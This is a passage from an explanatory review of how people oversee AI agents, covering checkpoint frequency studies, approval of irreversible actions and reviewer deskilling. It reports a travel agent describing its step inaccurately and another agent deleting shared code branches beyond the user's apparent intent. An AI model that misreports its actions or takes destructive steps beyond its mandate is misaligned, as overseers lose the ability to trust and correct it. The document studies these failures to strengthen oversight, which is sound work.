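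A plan can prevent misunderstandings about the goal, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves one can't catch a wrong detail in a later action. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, saw such a mistake when an agent booking travel listed its action as choosing 4 July while the screen showed 9 July. Approving a plan with the right date would not have prevented this, and because the agent's description of the step was false, a reviewer would have had to look at the calendar to notice the mistake.

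People may find more errors in an agent's work if they help make the decisions. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Pista, an agent that divides spreadsheet work into steps. At each step, the user can see the formula and the cells it uses, ask a question, or change the step. If the user changes a step, Pista redoes any later work that depends on it. Sabouri and colleagues report that the 16 people who tried Pista found errors that a review at the end would have missed. These users also understood the task better, but they had to stay involved throughout, which removes much of the convenience of delegating the work.

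### How often to stop the agent

Zhou and colleagues treat how often a user should check an agent's work as a problem of saving time. Each check takes a few seconds. If the user finds an error, they have to look back for the first wrong step, explain how to fix it, and wait while the agent redoes everything from that point.

Suppose a task has 16 steps of ten seconds each and the agent makes a mistake in step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 15 steps, which takes 150 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent has to redo only three steps, which takes 30 seconds. But if the mistake is in step 16, the earlier check saves no time.

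Zhou and colleagues used a calculation of this kind to place checkpoints in three simulated tasks: online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The 48 participants averaged 229 seconds per task with checkpoints and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, a saving of 13.5%. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when the error came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Most participants (81%) preferred checkpoints.

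The researchers simulated a range of checking rates, but the participants didn't try approving every step. In the simulations, total time was high with very few checks, fell as checks became more frequent, and rose again as the user approached checking every step. The best rate depended on the agent's accuracy. For a 16-step task, the calculated best rate was a check after nearly every step if the agent got 70% of steps right, and only a final check if it got 99% right.

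At 99% accuracy per step, the agent completes 16 steps without a mistake 85% of the time, so earlier checks would find little. Over 200 steps, the chance of a flawless run falls to 13%. More accurate agents therefore need fewer checks per step, but people also give them longer tasks.

These results probably overstate how well people review an agent's work. Six of the seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to stay alert, and each task had a clear correct result. The calculation also covers only time and assumes that the agent can redo any faulty step. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

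### Closer checks on irreversible actions

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 50 of which would be hard to undo, and the only harmful action is among those 50. Studying every action for 15 seconds would take a reviewer more than four hours. Clicking through the requests at two seconds each would take 33 minutes, but the experiment with paid testers suggests that the harmful action would then probably get through. Reviewing only the 50 hard-to-undo actions, for a minute each, would take 50 minutes, and the reviewer would be less likely to approve requests out of habit because they would see far fewer of them.

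Developers already divide actions in roughly this way. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because users can review and undo the edits. An automated checker reviews most other actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's web agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

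When an agent asks for approval matters as much as which actions it asks about. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* says that a request made after an irreversible action only notifies the reviewer and gives them no control. To make mistakes easier to undo, *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents save a draft instead of sending a message, move a file to the recycle bin instead of deleting it, and do a trial run where possible.

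A fixed list of risky commands won't always be enough, because the risk can depend on what the user meant. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project). The agent started deleting branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A useful approval request would have to show which branches would be deleted and who would lose them. Even then, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes, an interruption helps only if the person thinks about it instead of clicking out of habit.

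Checks on irreversible actions also do little to catch ordinary bad work. The silent defects in the Python study and the estimated aquarium price were both easy to reverse, but only if someone noticed them. After Anthropic made the automated checker the default, it still advised people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Reviewers who lose practice

All of these methods need reviewers who can recognise a mistake if they look. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that relying on agents erodes this ability. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", which is that operators of automated systems lose the practice they need for the rare occasions when they must take over. Careless approvals could also become training data and teach later systems that the approved work was good.

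Mitchell and colleagues draw most of their evidence from other kinds of automation and AI use, not from long-term studies of people supervising agents. Still, the large gap between beginners and advanced programmers in the Python study suggests that losing skill could matter a lot. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and preserving their skills in the subject. These measures could help reviewers who once knew how to do the work, but they would do less for those who could never have done it themselves.
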